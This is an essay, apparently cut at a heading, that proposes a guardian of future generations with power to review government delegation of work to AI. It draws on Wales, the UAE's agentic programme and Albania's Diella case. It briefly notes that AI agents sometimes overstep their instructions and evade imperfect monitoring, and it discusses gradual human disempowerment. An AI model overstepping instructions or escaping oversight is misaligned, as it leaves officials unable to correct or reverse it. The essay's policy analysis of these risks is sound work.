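# A Future-Generations Check on Delegating Government Functions to AI

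## Guardians of future generations and the automation of government

A guardian of future generations is a public office or body that represents the interests of people not yet born in government decisions. Those people cannot vote, sue or lobby, yet they will live with the debts and institutions that today's governments leave them. A few states have tried such an office, usually with a focus on the environment.

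Governments have started to delegate some of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). Delegation means letting an AI system perform a task or make a decision that belongs to a public authority, while the authority keeps the legal power to take it back. Sometimes the authority can no longer do so in practice, because the staff who knew the work have left or nobody else can run the software. It has then ceded control. Future generations inherit these delegations, which raises the question of whether a guardian should have a say before they are made. This is a proposal, and no office has that role today.

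A guardian's power over decisions could be weak or strong. A guardian with the power of review can examine a decision, call for the information behind it and publish recommendations, but the authority that made the decision keeps control of it. One with the power of delay, or suspensive power, can hold up a decision for a fixed time but not block it permanently. One with a veto can block a decision unless a legislature or an electorate overrides the veto through an agreed procedure.

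### The commissioner in Wales

The best current example of a guardian is the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Derek Walker, who runs a small office in Cardiff. In May 2026, the news site Wales247 described Wales as the only country with this statutory role, though Israel and Hungary set up parliamentary offices for future generations before Wales.

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* established the post of commissioner. Section 18 requires the commissioner to "act as a guardian" of later generations' ability to meet their own needs, and to monitor whether public bodies meet the well-being objectives that the Act makes them set. The Welsh Ministers appoint the commissioner after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. In *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for Senedd members, Minnis (2026) gives the term as seven years and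 counts 55 public bodies under the Act. They include the Welsh Ministers, the local councils, the health boards and the Welsh Revenue Authority, all of which handle routine casework of a kind suited to automation. No UK government department is on the list, so the commissioner's remit excludes the department that pays most welfare benefits in Wales.

Within that remit, the commissioner may advise, review and recommend. They can advise any public body, and anyone else whose actions might contribute to the Act's goals. In a review under section 20, the commissioner examines how far a body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can require the body to provide relevant information unless another law forbids it. The review can cover steps that the body "proposes to take" as well as steps it has already taken, so it can begin before anyone switches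 on an automated system.

A review's recommendations carry some legal weight. Under section 22, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it is satisfied that it has "good reason" not to or decides on an alternative course. In either case, it must publish its response and its reasons. The body that receives a recommendation therefore decides, in the first instance, whether its own reason for not following it is good enough. *Meet the Commissioner*, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' own account of the role, states that a review cannot overturn specific decisions a body has already made and that the commissioner cannot intervene in planning decisions.

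Minnis calls the section 20 review the commissioner's strongest power. The office has carried out or announced only three in ten years, none of them about AI in government. The previous commissioner, Sophie Howe, carried out one review of public procurement and one of how the Welsh Government applies the Act. Walker announced the third, on energy policy, in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). The commissioner can choose whether to review any body, while the Auditor General for Wales must examine each of the 55 bodies at least once in each electoral cycle.

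Most of the office's influence comes from persuasion. *Cymru Can*, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' 2026 briefing for the incoming Welsh Government, reports that 89 per cent of the bodies under the Act responded to the 50 recommendations in the office's 2025 report, and that they had so far adopted 22 per cent and accepted another 30 per cent. These are the office's own figures, and the duty in section 22 covers only recommendations that follow a review, so the bodies were free to decline. Adopting or accepting about half of fairly demanding advice is a respectable result for persuasion, but it is less clear that persuasion would work as well on a finance ministry that expects automation to save a thousand salaries.

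AI has a modest place in the office's seven-year strategy. The briefing mentions it once, alongside food, as an area of focus within the mission on a "well-being economy", one of the strategy's five missions. The briefing does not connect AI with the separate mission on how public bodies apply the Act.

The Act may soon change. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, promised in its manifesto for the 2026 Senedd election to review it and to work with the commissioner so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". The commissioner had already asked for a review that includes a public dialogue, and according to the briefing, all parties support one. A review would be the natural time to add a power over automation, but neither the manifesto promise nor the commissioner's recommendation for a review mentions AI.

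In November 2026, Walker, the commissioner, also called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place, as Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (2026). CPRW, a Welsh countryside charity, soon backed the call. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, described a pause that would last until the combined environmental impact of the sites had been fully assessed.

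The call for a moratorium was only a request to the Welsh Government, from a guardian who has no power to stop a planning application. It concerned buildings, not the automation of government. Even during a moratorium, a Welsh council could hand its casework to an AI system on servers in another country.

### Four levels of delegation

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using other software. As of late 2026, agents can read files, fill in forms, write and run code, and coordinate with other agents. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also make mistakes and sometimes overstep their instructions, and methods for monitoring them are imperfect.

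In the mildest form of delegation, AI advises an official, who then decides. The Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved a system like this in September 2026. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, describes 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects and make recommendations to ministers. Judges also take advice from AI, on a smaller scale. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite the American federal judge Kevin Newsom, who has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes. They add that a judge may have no duty to disclose the practice, so such delegation can spread without any decision that a guardian could review.

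A government goes further when it lets AI decide individual cases. Private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage. Schneier and Sanders say about thirty million Americans have a stake in this, and they object most to systems that override the recommendations of a patient's own doctor. They also describe a newer federal programme that pays vendors to use AI to quickly reject requests for treatment that the government considers wasteful. They note that the same technology could serve the opposite policy, such as approving necessary care faster.

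Examples of AI setting general rules and budgets, rather than deciding single cases, are less clear-cut. Schneier and Sanders place the first law written entirely by AI in Brazil in 2023, but legislators still had to pass it. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* reports that the UAE Cabinet approved an AI-powered "regulatory intelligence" system in April 2025. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Delegation would be complete if, for example, an AI system set the rate of a benefit, or divided a health budget among hospitals, without a vote before the decision took effect. An error in a general rule affects everyone under it, rather than the one claimant harmed by an error in a single case.

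The deepest level is AI that runs the systems through which government acts, such as the payment system, the population register, and the channels that carry instructions between ministries. The Dubai Media Office lists UAE Pass, the UAE's digital identity service, among the country's integrated government systems. If AI agents ran a service like that from end to end, other offices would depend on them to verify people's identities. A minister who wanted to withdraw the agents might have to send the order through a channel that the agents operate. No government appears to have gone this far with AI, though the UAE's new shared platform for agents is a step in that direction.

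The line between advising and deciding is the one most likely to disappear unnoticed. Suppose a benefits agency decides one million claims a year and, without AI, needs 1,000 caseworkers. Each caseworker handles 1,000 claims a year. With 220 working days of seven and a half hours, that is between four and five claims a day, with a little over an hour and a half for each. If the agency then buys an AI system that recommends an answer to every claim and keeps 50 people to approve the recommendations, each of them has 20,000 claims a year to approve. That is about 90 a day, with about five minutes for each.

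The agency can still truthfully say that an official signs every decision. The arrangement does let staff approve easy claims quickly and spend their time on hard ones, provided someone other than the AI can tell which claims are hard. With five minutes per claim, staff will mostly have to rely on the AI's sorting. The agency would then have moved from AI that advises to AI that decides, without any change in law or written procedure.

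### Half of a government in two years

The most ambitious programme now under way is in the UAE. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that the federal government would move half of its work to agentic AI within two years. Middle East AI News reports that the government presented its first four working agents in May, and that 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints in June to build their own. Early uses were transactional, such as tax auditing and procurement, but by August the programme had moved on to policy-making and strategic foresight.

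On 25 November the Cabinet met to set out the next stage (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). It approved a comprehensive government strategy for agentic AI and endorsed the launch of FedAI, the National Integrated Agentic AI Ecosystem (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). Ministries can develop and run agents on this shared platform instead of each building a separate system. Two days later the government named the first 17 partners that will supply FedAI with models and tools. They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the local firm Arabic.AI (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026).

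Gokulan reports that, under the strategy, the government wants to at least halve the time it takes to complete operations and develop strategies, improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90 per cent, and keep at least 90 per cent of its agentic systems inside secure government infrastructure. Al Amir reports that federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions through 1,633 digital services in the past year.

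Reports of the UAE's 50 per cent target differ on what it covers and on the role AI will play. Gokulan applies it to "sectors, services and processes". ANI (2026), in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, applies it to "operations, services, and tasks" and describes the result as "agentic AI-driven models". Ata (2026), in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, writes of models "supported by" agentic AI. None of them explains how the 50 per cent would be measured. Half of all tasks could consist largely of routine work such as appointment reminders, or it could include every tax assessment in the country. An official may still make the decision in a process that AI supports, but probably not in one that AI drives. Until the government publishes its method of counting, the target is rather poor evidence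 of how much authority will pass to AI, though it does show the government's ambition.

Officials talk about human control. According to ANI, the guiding principle of the strategic part of the programme is "human leads, AI enables", and the workshop that launched it in August presented a framework for classifying tasks. This framework could be what a guardian would want if it identifies the tasks that agents may not take over, but ANI does not describe the classes. At a national retreat in May, Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, said more generally that technology must serve people and called this the country's "enduring commitment to future generations", according to the Dubai Media Office. He has also described AI as an "executive partner" in government operations, which is hard to reconcile with a role that only enables.

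The government also plans to train more than 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, with help from nine technology companies. Employees who understand the agents will supervise them better. But the training teaches them to work with agents, which is a different skill from doing the work themselves once the agents are no longer available.

### What a guardian could do about it today

No guardian of future generations has the power to delay or veto decisions like these. In the UAE, a national committee runs the project under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs. The country has a minister of state for government development and the future, Ohood Al Roumi, but Ata shows her promoting the programme's training partnerships. She belongs to the government carrying out the plan, and a guardian would need to be independent of it.

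The Welsh commissioner comes closest, with a general power of review that would probably cover automation when it is part of how a body pursues its well-being objectives. Suppose the benefits agency were on the Welsh list and announced that AI would decide all its claims from next spring. The commissioner could open a section 20 review straight away, demand the staffing plan and the contract, and recommend that the agency keep several hundred caseworkers in case it needs to return to human decisions. The agency could reply that the salaries would pay for better services elsewhere, publish that reply, and carry on. It would not have to wait for the recommendation, because nothing in sections 20 to 22 of the Act suspends a decision during a review. The review of the Welsh Government took about a year, so an agency that gave its caseworkers three months' notice would have none left by the time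 a report arrived.

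## What the guardian would be protecting

A legislature that wanted to give a guardian power over automation would first have to decide what the guardian should protect. It could choose a welfare mandate, which covers later people's health, income, safety and public services, or a self-government mandate, which covers their ability to run their own affairs, including the ability to take a function back from an AI system.

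Official texts tend to include both welfare and freedom of choice without ranking them. UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) opens with an article on "needs and interests", followed by one headed "Freedom of choice". The Welsh commissioner guards later generations' ability to meet their own needs, which a lawyer could read as protecting either their welfare or their freedom. Proposals for new guardians often lean towards welfare. Read's *Guardians of the Future* suggests a jury-style body of ordinary British citizens that could veto laws likely to seriously harm society later and initiate laws that preserve future people's basic needs and interests.

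In *Representing future generations*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010) defends the narrower aim. He argues that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and let later people look after the rest of their own welfare. The trustees would protect "competent control", a future majority's ability to form a settled, informed judgment and act on it. In the less demanding of Thompson's two versions, each generation must leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has itself.

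### One system, two verdicts

Suppose caseworkers at the invented benefits agency get 5 per cent of its million yearly claims wrong and an AI system would get 2 per cent wrong, making 30,000 fewer wrong decisions a year. Suppose also that the agency would let its caseworkers go, and that within a few years nobody outside the supplier could explain how the system weighs evidence. A guardian with a welfare mandate would probably approve the system, but one with a self-government mandate would object, because a later parliament could pass a new benefits law that only the supplier was able to carry out.

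If the AI system instead got 8 per cent of claims wrong, but the agency kept all 1,000 caseworkers and could switch the system off at any time, only the welfare guardian would have grounds to object.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the first situation on the scale of a whole state. Citizens might still vote, and government might look efficient and even benevolent, while they found it harder and harder to understand, criticise or influence it. A government that considered only welfare could get there by sensible steps. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that it can be rational to delegate to an AI system whose aims differ somewhat from one's own, if it is capable enough to do better on the problems likely to arise.

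A careful welfare guardian would still worry about control, since a system that nobody can remove will do harm if it gets worse. The two mandates therefore agree more often than the example suggests. They disagree when the benefits are large and look secure, because a welfare guardian could then accept a permanent loss of control in exchange for them, which a self-government guardian could not do.

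Citizens can govern themselves without all understanding the software. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares AI with elected representatives, to whom citizens delegate lawmaking without losing their freedom, as long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them. For AI, that means some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them and institutions can revise them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not meet that definition. A guardian would have to act well before people were permanently disempowered, but the definition is a useful reminder that not every chatbot threatens democracy.

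### The argument for keeping the choice open

The case for a self-government mandate over AI runs as follows.

1. Later people will live under a delegation that they never agreed to.
2. The officials who approve it gain from it now and bear little of its later cost.
3. A government can usually hand a function over later if it waits, while taking one back tends to get harder with time.
4. When nobody can tell whether a delegation is reversible, the government should therefore hold the choice open.

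The point about consent is true, but it applies equally to every constitution, railway and national debt. Thomas Jefferson took it seriously enough to suggest to James Madison in 1789 that constitutions should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that people who leave a law standing tacitly accept it. *Whose Constitution?* (2019) takes a position between theirs, rejecting very rigid constitutions and favouring recurring reviews.

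It is also unclear whether earlier generations bind later ones. *Constitutions and Future Generations* raises the possibility that a generation could dismiss its predecessors' constitution, much as a country dismisses foreign laws, and write a new one. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) disputes that today's decisions govern future people at all.

That reply works better for a constitution than for a delegation. A parliament needs only an afternoon to repeal the law that authorised the agency's AI system, but it cannot produce 950 experienced caseworkers by legislation. *A Fiduciary Conception of Democracy* argues similarly, about oil and pollution, that the power to dismiss a government is little help to voters who arrive after the irreversible decisions. Later people's lack of consent therefore matters only where they cannot undo what they inherit, so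 most of the argument depends on the claim that delegated functions are hard to take back.

The claim about officials has more evidence behind it for politics in general than for AI. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, reviews research that traces short-termism to voters who discount the future, politicians who need results before an election, lobbies with short horizons and the absence of future people from the process. Rose also quotes an acknowledgement in an Israeli parliamentary document that politicians sometimes expect a difficulty to become "the problem of another government or another Knesset".

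The evidence on AI is thinner. In *Government may need to rethink its search area*, the consultants Bolton and Ainsley (2026) report that automating contact with citizens brings smaller improvements than British departments expect. They think the efficiencies behind the government's 2025 spending targets are more likely to come from back-office work. So departments are under pressure to find savings and sometimes misjudge where they are, but this doesn't show that they ignore the cost of reversing automation.

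Reading officials' business cases would test the claim about them. If each caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the benefits agency saves £38 million a year by cutting 950 of them. A five-year business case would count £190 million in savings and leave out the cost of recruiting and training replacements in year eight. If most real business cases count the early savings and omit the later costs in this way, the claim holds. Even then, future generations share in the gain, since savings now can mean less debt for them to repay.

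The claim that taking back gets harder has a plausible mechanism behind it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation for technological lock-in to people who delegate to AI:

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $n_A$ is the number of users who rely on AI, $P_A$ is the quality of their results, $C_A$ is the effort they spend, and $r$ is the benefit each user gets from every additional user. The left-hand side is what a single user gets from relying on AI. The model assumes that quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread undetected and people lose the ability to judge results.

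As an invented example, suppose AI halves the effort a government office needs, so that $C_A$ is 0.5, and $r$ is 0.1. In this model, the first office to adopt AI gets 95 per cent of cases right and scores 2.0. Once ten offices have adopted it, each gets only 80 per cent right but scores 2.6, because they share data and procedures. An office that went back to manual work alone would need full effort to get 95 per cent right, and would score about 1. Every office therefore has a reason to keep using AI, even though the public gets worse decisions than it did at the start. In practice, whether quality falls depends partly on how fast staff lose their skills.

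The asymmetry fails where waiting also closes options. Suppose an AI system that sorts emergency calls would save 200 lives a year. A two-year delay would mean 400 more deaths, which no later decision could undo. A state with a shrinking workforce might be unable to pay for enough caseworkers, and refusing AI would then leave claims unanswered. A state could also lose a cyber conflict because its rivals' systems acted in seconds while its own waited for human approval. Ministers can cite rivals to justify almost anything, so a guardian should ask what exactly the state would lose by waiting, and by when. If the answer is convincing, delegating and waiting are both irreversible, and the guardian has to compare the losses.

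With that qualification, economics gives some support to holding doubtful cases open. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises the work of Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has extra value. An ordinary calculation of expected benefits misses this value if it treats the decision as a one-time choice. The result depends on learning something while waiting, so a guardian who delayed the benefits agency for a year without a trial, an audit or any other source of information would gain little. The losses from waiting can also exceed the extra value.

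Holding a case open doesn't have to delay adoption, either. The agency could start using the AI system at once and keep enough caseworkers to run the service without it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) goes further and puts decisions with irreversible consequences in a "Non-Delegable Core" that governments may never hand to algorithms, however capable. The argument from asymmetry supports only a presumption, which a government can rebut by showing either that it could take the function back or that waiting would do more harm.

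### The case for moving fast

*The Agentic State*, a white paper by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), makes the opposing case most fully. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of Estonia. According to EDRM's *The Agentic State* (2025), a later version with contributions from more than 20 digital government leaders appeared at a summit in Tallinn in October 2025.

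Ilves and colleagues argue that governments perform badly now, citing trillions lost to misallocated resources, unmet needs and failing institutions, and organisations built for stability that cope poorly with shocks. Their example of an unmet need is a single mother without citizenship who gives birth outside her home jurisdiction, with insecure housing and urgent medical problems. Standard online services do not fit her case, and redesigning them by hand is expensive. Even Estonia has spent millions of euros on services for a few major life events. AI agents could assemble a service for her at almost no extra cost. In the back office, agents would decide cases according to performance targets and pass only unusual ones to people.

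They add that governments which move faster will create openings for private innovation, growth and exports in fields such as health and energy. Others share the urgency. Friends of Europe's *The agentic state* warns that states which treat agents as a routine upgrade will lose public trust as private services pull ahead, and that outside platforms may end up setting the boundaries. IDB's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) urges Latin American and Caribbean countries to help shape the standards now. Parazzoli and Monge (2026) note in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* that Ukraine's Diia.AI already carries out government services through a chat interface.

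The argument from present failure is strong, and it applies to future generations too. They will inherit a weak state if this generation leaves one, so a guardian who considered only the risks of AI would protect them badly.

The white paper is less helpful on whether a government could reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. Its first version does not cover AI safety or the consequences for sovereignty in depth. It also predicts that many AI projects, as governments run them today, will fail, which is a good reason to keep delegation reversible. Most of the benefits it describes are compatible with that. The mother in the example could have her tailored service while the agency kept a reserve of trained staff. The main conflict is with the promised collapse in administrative spending, because the agency would be saving the salaries of the people who could take the work back.

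### Guessing what later people will want

Critics can object that a guardian has no idea what people in 2080 will want. Nobody can consult them, and Rose accepts that such bodies represent a "construed interest", one that somebody has to work out for them. This is a serious problem for a welfare mandate, because a guardian would have to predict, for example, which services people will value and how they will trade money against privacy.

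Thompson argues that this uncertainty supports the narrower mandate. The less we know about what later people will need, the more important it is that they can decide that for themselves. The trustee does not have to know whether they will prefer proportional representation or more referendums, and should leave them free to change the system. This answers most of the objection, but someone must still judge, with some guesswork, which staff, records and institutions competent control will require.

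*Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* points out that constitutional provisions meant to help future generations may threaten their sovereignty, because they are hard to amend. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, considers a range of proposed institutions for future generations and concludes that most would restrict a generation's authority over its own rules only to a limited extent. A guardian's power over AI would be easier to defend against this objection if a later parliament could abolish that power by ordinary law.

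A harder objection is that people in 2080 may like being governed by AI. They may regard human officials as we regard medieval surgeons, and resent paying to keep some in reserve. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) calls people who give up their decisions for comfort "happy slaves", but that label implies they have made a mistake, when they might have compared the two arrangements and chosen sensibly.

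A self-government mandate can allow for this. If people have a working alternative and keep choosing AI, the guardian has no grounds to object. The alternative matters because, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation, and deference would become unconditional if nobody felt qualified to resist a judgment they thought was superintelligent.

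The reply is incomplete, however. Suppose a large majority in 2080 votes, with full information, to close the reserve for good. Under Thompson's principle, the guardian should still resist, because that majority would leave the people of 2120 with less control than it had. The mandate does deny each generation one choice, that of deciding the matter for all later generations. Anyone who defends a self-government mandate has to accept that restriction openly.

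### A tax assessor and a pension trustee

An AI system might assess income tax accurately for twenty years, with few appeals, low costs and no party wanting to remove it. A welfare guardian would leave it alone. Whether a guardian with a self-government mandate would do the same depends on why nobody wants to remove it. People may have compared it with the alternatives and prefer it, or they may no longer be able to tell whether it is any good. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people can come to trust an AI system most in the very fields that are too complex for them to check its decisions, because those decisions look objective.

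A guardian could separate the two explanations by checking whether parliament can change the tax rates and see the assessor apply them correctly, and whether a taxpayer can appeal to a person who is able to work out the bill independently. The tax authority could also assess one return in every thousand by hand. With ten million returns, that is 10,000 a year, or the work of ten people at the benefits agency's pace. Ten people could not take over the whole function, but they could show whether the assessor still deserved its reputation. If the checks went well, the state would depend on the assessor but still control tax policy, so the guardian should let the system continue and ask for a fallback only if the price was reasonable.

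The pension trustee is a harder case because its purpose is to keep elected politicians out. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of a public pension fund so that no finance minister can raid it before an election. As Rose notes, states already sometimes hand part of a decision to outside human institutions so that politicians do not give in to short-term temptation. A welfare guardian would probably welcome the AI trustee because it protects future pensioners from current voters. But under a strict reading of self-government, the trustee would be unacceptable, and so would most independent central banks.

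Thompson's version is less strict and allows constraints that a majority needs to reach a settled and informed judgment. It would permit a rule that parliament must vote twice, with an election in between, before changing the trustee's instructions, but not a trustee that no parliament could ever instruct or replace.

The protection from politicians comes from the law, so a board of human trustees could provide it just as well. The government would have to justify the use of AI separately, for instance by showing better returns, and would also have to show that somebody could supervise the system. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law, which has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislature and may drift from their original goals. Its doctrines set out when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate and which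 procedures keep the agency in line. A guardian could approve the pension trustee on similar terms if human managers could take over the portfolio. If the AI system held investments that only it understood, the guardian should refuse, even if the returns were excellent.

### What courts, auditors and data-protection bodies leave uncovered

Governments that automate already face several kinds of outside scrutiny, which a guardian should not repeat. Courts provide the most powerful kind. Collins (2026), in *Keynote speech by Hon Judith Collins KC at TechLaw.Fest 2026*, lists cases on welfare fraud profiling in the Netherlands, live facial recognition by British police and a spreadsheet-based tool for visa decisions in Canada. All concerned the treatment of people alive at the time. Collins, who heads New Zealand's Law Commission, says legal remedies are often slow and retrospective and depend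 on people knowing enough to complain.

One of the New Zealand cases shows that a claim can depend on harm to a particular person. An automated system at the Ministry of Social Development sent two debt collection letters based on incorrect information. The High Court confirmed that the ministry had breached a privacy principle but found no interference with privacy, because the letters had not significantly affected the person who received them. A claimant who complained that the ministry was losing the ability to work without the system would find it even harder to show personal harm. The Maastricht Principles, a statement on the human rights of future generations available from the human rights organisation GI-ESCR, state that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present time. That may help lawyers argue on behalf of future generations, but it does not provide a claimant to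 bring the case.

Data-protection bodies check whether an agency handles personal information lawfully, accurately and securely, but people not yet born have no personal information to protect. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* observes that many AI policies focus on the immediate quality of a decision, such as its accuracy, bias or effect on privacy, and miss how repeated reliance affects people's abilities. The impact assessments that Collins recommends cover privacy, human rights, bias, security, accessibility and the views of affected communities. They do not expressly cover whether staff could take the work back, although Collins says elsewhere in the speech that a government that cannot fall back from an AI system has not governed the risk.

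Auditors come closest to filling the gap. They can examine an agency even when nobody has complained, and a good value-for-money audit could include the cost of returning the work to people. A government could ask its auditor to report on reversibility, which would avoid the expense of a new power for the guardian. In Wales, this could be part of the Auditor General's regular examinations. But auditors mostly report on what a body has already done, and they do not usually delay a decision while they examine it. At the benefits agency, the caseworkers could be gone before a court upheld the individual decisions, the data-protection body approved the records and the auditor confirmed the £38 million saving.

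## Which decisions would come before the guardian

A guardian can examine only the decisions that a rule, called the trigger, brings before it. A legislature has to write the trigger without knowing what form later delegations will take. A ruling in Albania in October 2026 showed that even a highly public delegation can fall outside the categories that a court may examine.

### The case against Albania's virtual minister

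In September 2025 Albania's president signed two decrees, one appointing the prime minister, Edi Rama, and the other his cabinet. Both contained provisions about Diella, an AI system the government presented as a minister. Rama said Diella would oversee public tenders and make them completely transparent, according to a sceptical opinion piece in European Western Balkans (2025).

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the provisions. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and assigned powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

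The court ruled on 8 October 2026, and its announcement appears in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The judges described the question as new and set out the principle that using AI cannot change who holds public powers under the constitution or who answers for them. A technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace such powers.

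The court still rejected the request because it found no ground for reviewing the decrees. It can review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but it found that these provisions had a legal effect only on the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. It can also settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the MPs had no standing to bring one because they were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it. The court's power to check the eligibility of constitutional office-holders did not apply either, because Diella was not an office-holder, whatever the decrees called it.

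The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the majority described Diella as a program without legal personality, a tool for processing data in public procurement. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

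The majority's reasoning is coherent. If no public power can pass to a program, the decrees transferred none, and officials remain responsible for every tender. But this settles only who is legally responsible. A guardian would also need to know how procurement staff use Diella's output and whether they could still assess the bids without it, which the court did not have to find out to reach its conclusion.

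The legal form of a decision can determine whether a court looks at its substance. In March 2026 the same court examined a government decision that had temporarily blocked TikTok, in a case brought by two media organisations, and treated the block as a normative act. The Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions March April 2026* (2026) reports that the court found the decision had itself set the essential elements of the restriction, although the constitution lets only a law restrict the freedom in question. A block on an app applies to everyone in the country, so it is easy to classify as a general rule. Delegation to AI often starts with a contract or an internal instruction, which looks even less like a general rule than the decrees did.

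Albania had no other body to fill the gap either. A human rights group and a research centre (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025) found that its official AI guidance was not binding and set up no mechanism for oversight or assessing effects on human rights.

A guardian's founding law could remove both obstacles the MPs met. It could let the guardian go to court without showing harm to itself or anyone alive today. It could also define the trigger by what happens inside an agency, whatever legal act the agency used, if any. The Welsh commissioner can already begin a review without a decree or a statute, but three reviews in ten years suggest that a guardian needs some cases to reach it automatically.

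### Delegations that already need a law

The most formal trigger would be a bill that allows an AI system to make decisions. The guardian would examine each such bill while legislators could still amend it. This trigger would work only where automation requires a statute.

Germany comes close to that. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A guardian in Germany could therefore ask to see each new provision of this kind. However, benefits offices work under a looser section of the social code, which allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

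Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, provide a better model for a trigger. An authority may automate decisions only by following processing rules that people have written in advance, and an official must first assess anything that calls for judgment in the individual case. Before using an automated procedure, the authority must make a formal decision to introduce it. This decision gives a guardian a dated document to respond to, and it adds little work for the authority, which has to produce the document anyway.

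Both countries regulate only decisions that no official makes, so an agency can avoid the rules by having an official sign each decision. The benefits agency would avoid them this way, because its 50 officials approve the AI system's recommendations. Finland also requires automated decisions to follow rules written by people, whereas modern AI learns from data. An agency that wants to use such a system will therefore tend to say that it only advises officials.

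The European Union's AI Act depends less on whether an official signs the decision. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits, with some exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. A public body using such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand and register its use in an EU database. Registration would be a convenient trigger for the guardian's review because it must happen before the body starts using the system. The assessment covers the people affected, the likely harms and the plans for human oversight, but not whether staff could take the work back.

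The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until August 2030 to comply. A body that automates before December 2027 can therefore delay compliance by more than two years, and its caseworkers may leave in that time.

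Administrative law offers some guidance on how specific a legal authorisation should be. Caputo applies American doctrines to the use of AI to govern AI, but they are just as relevant to other public work. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It must also delegate major questions explicitly, so an agency cannot claim a sweeping new power under a vague old statute. It may be best not to delegate some matters at all.

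If these doctrines applied to the benefits agency, permission to "use digital tools" would not cover handing a million decisions to AI. The agency would need an authorisation that named the task, and another for each new use. A guardian could treat any use outside the authorisation as a new delegation.

Caputo also explains how judges supervise experts whose work they cannot fully assess. The judges check whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, rather than plausible ones it thought of later. A guardian could likewise require the agency to state its reasons when it gives notice of a plan. If the agency wrote that it was automating to shorten waiting times, and then cut 950 posts while waiting times stayed the same, the guardian would have good cause to reopen the case. American agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules. A similar right would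 let caseworkers and claimants alert the guardian to a delegation the agency had not reported.

Caputo's analysis, which he calls preliminary, is limited here because the rules on when Congress may delegate assume that somebody asks for power or receives it in a visible act. An agency that already has the power to decide claims can change how it decides them without asking the legislature.

### Contracts, caseloads, staff and the off switch

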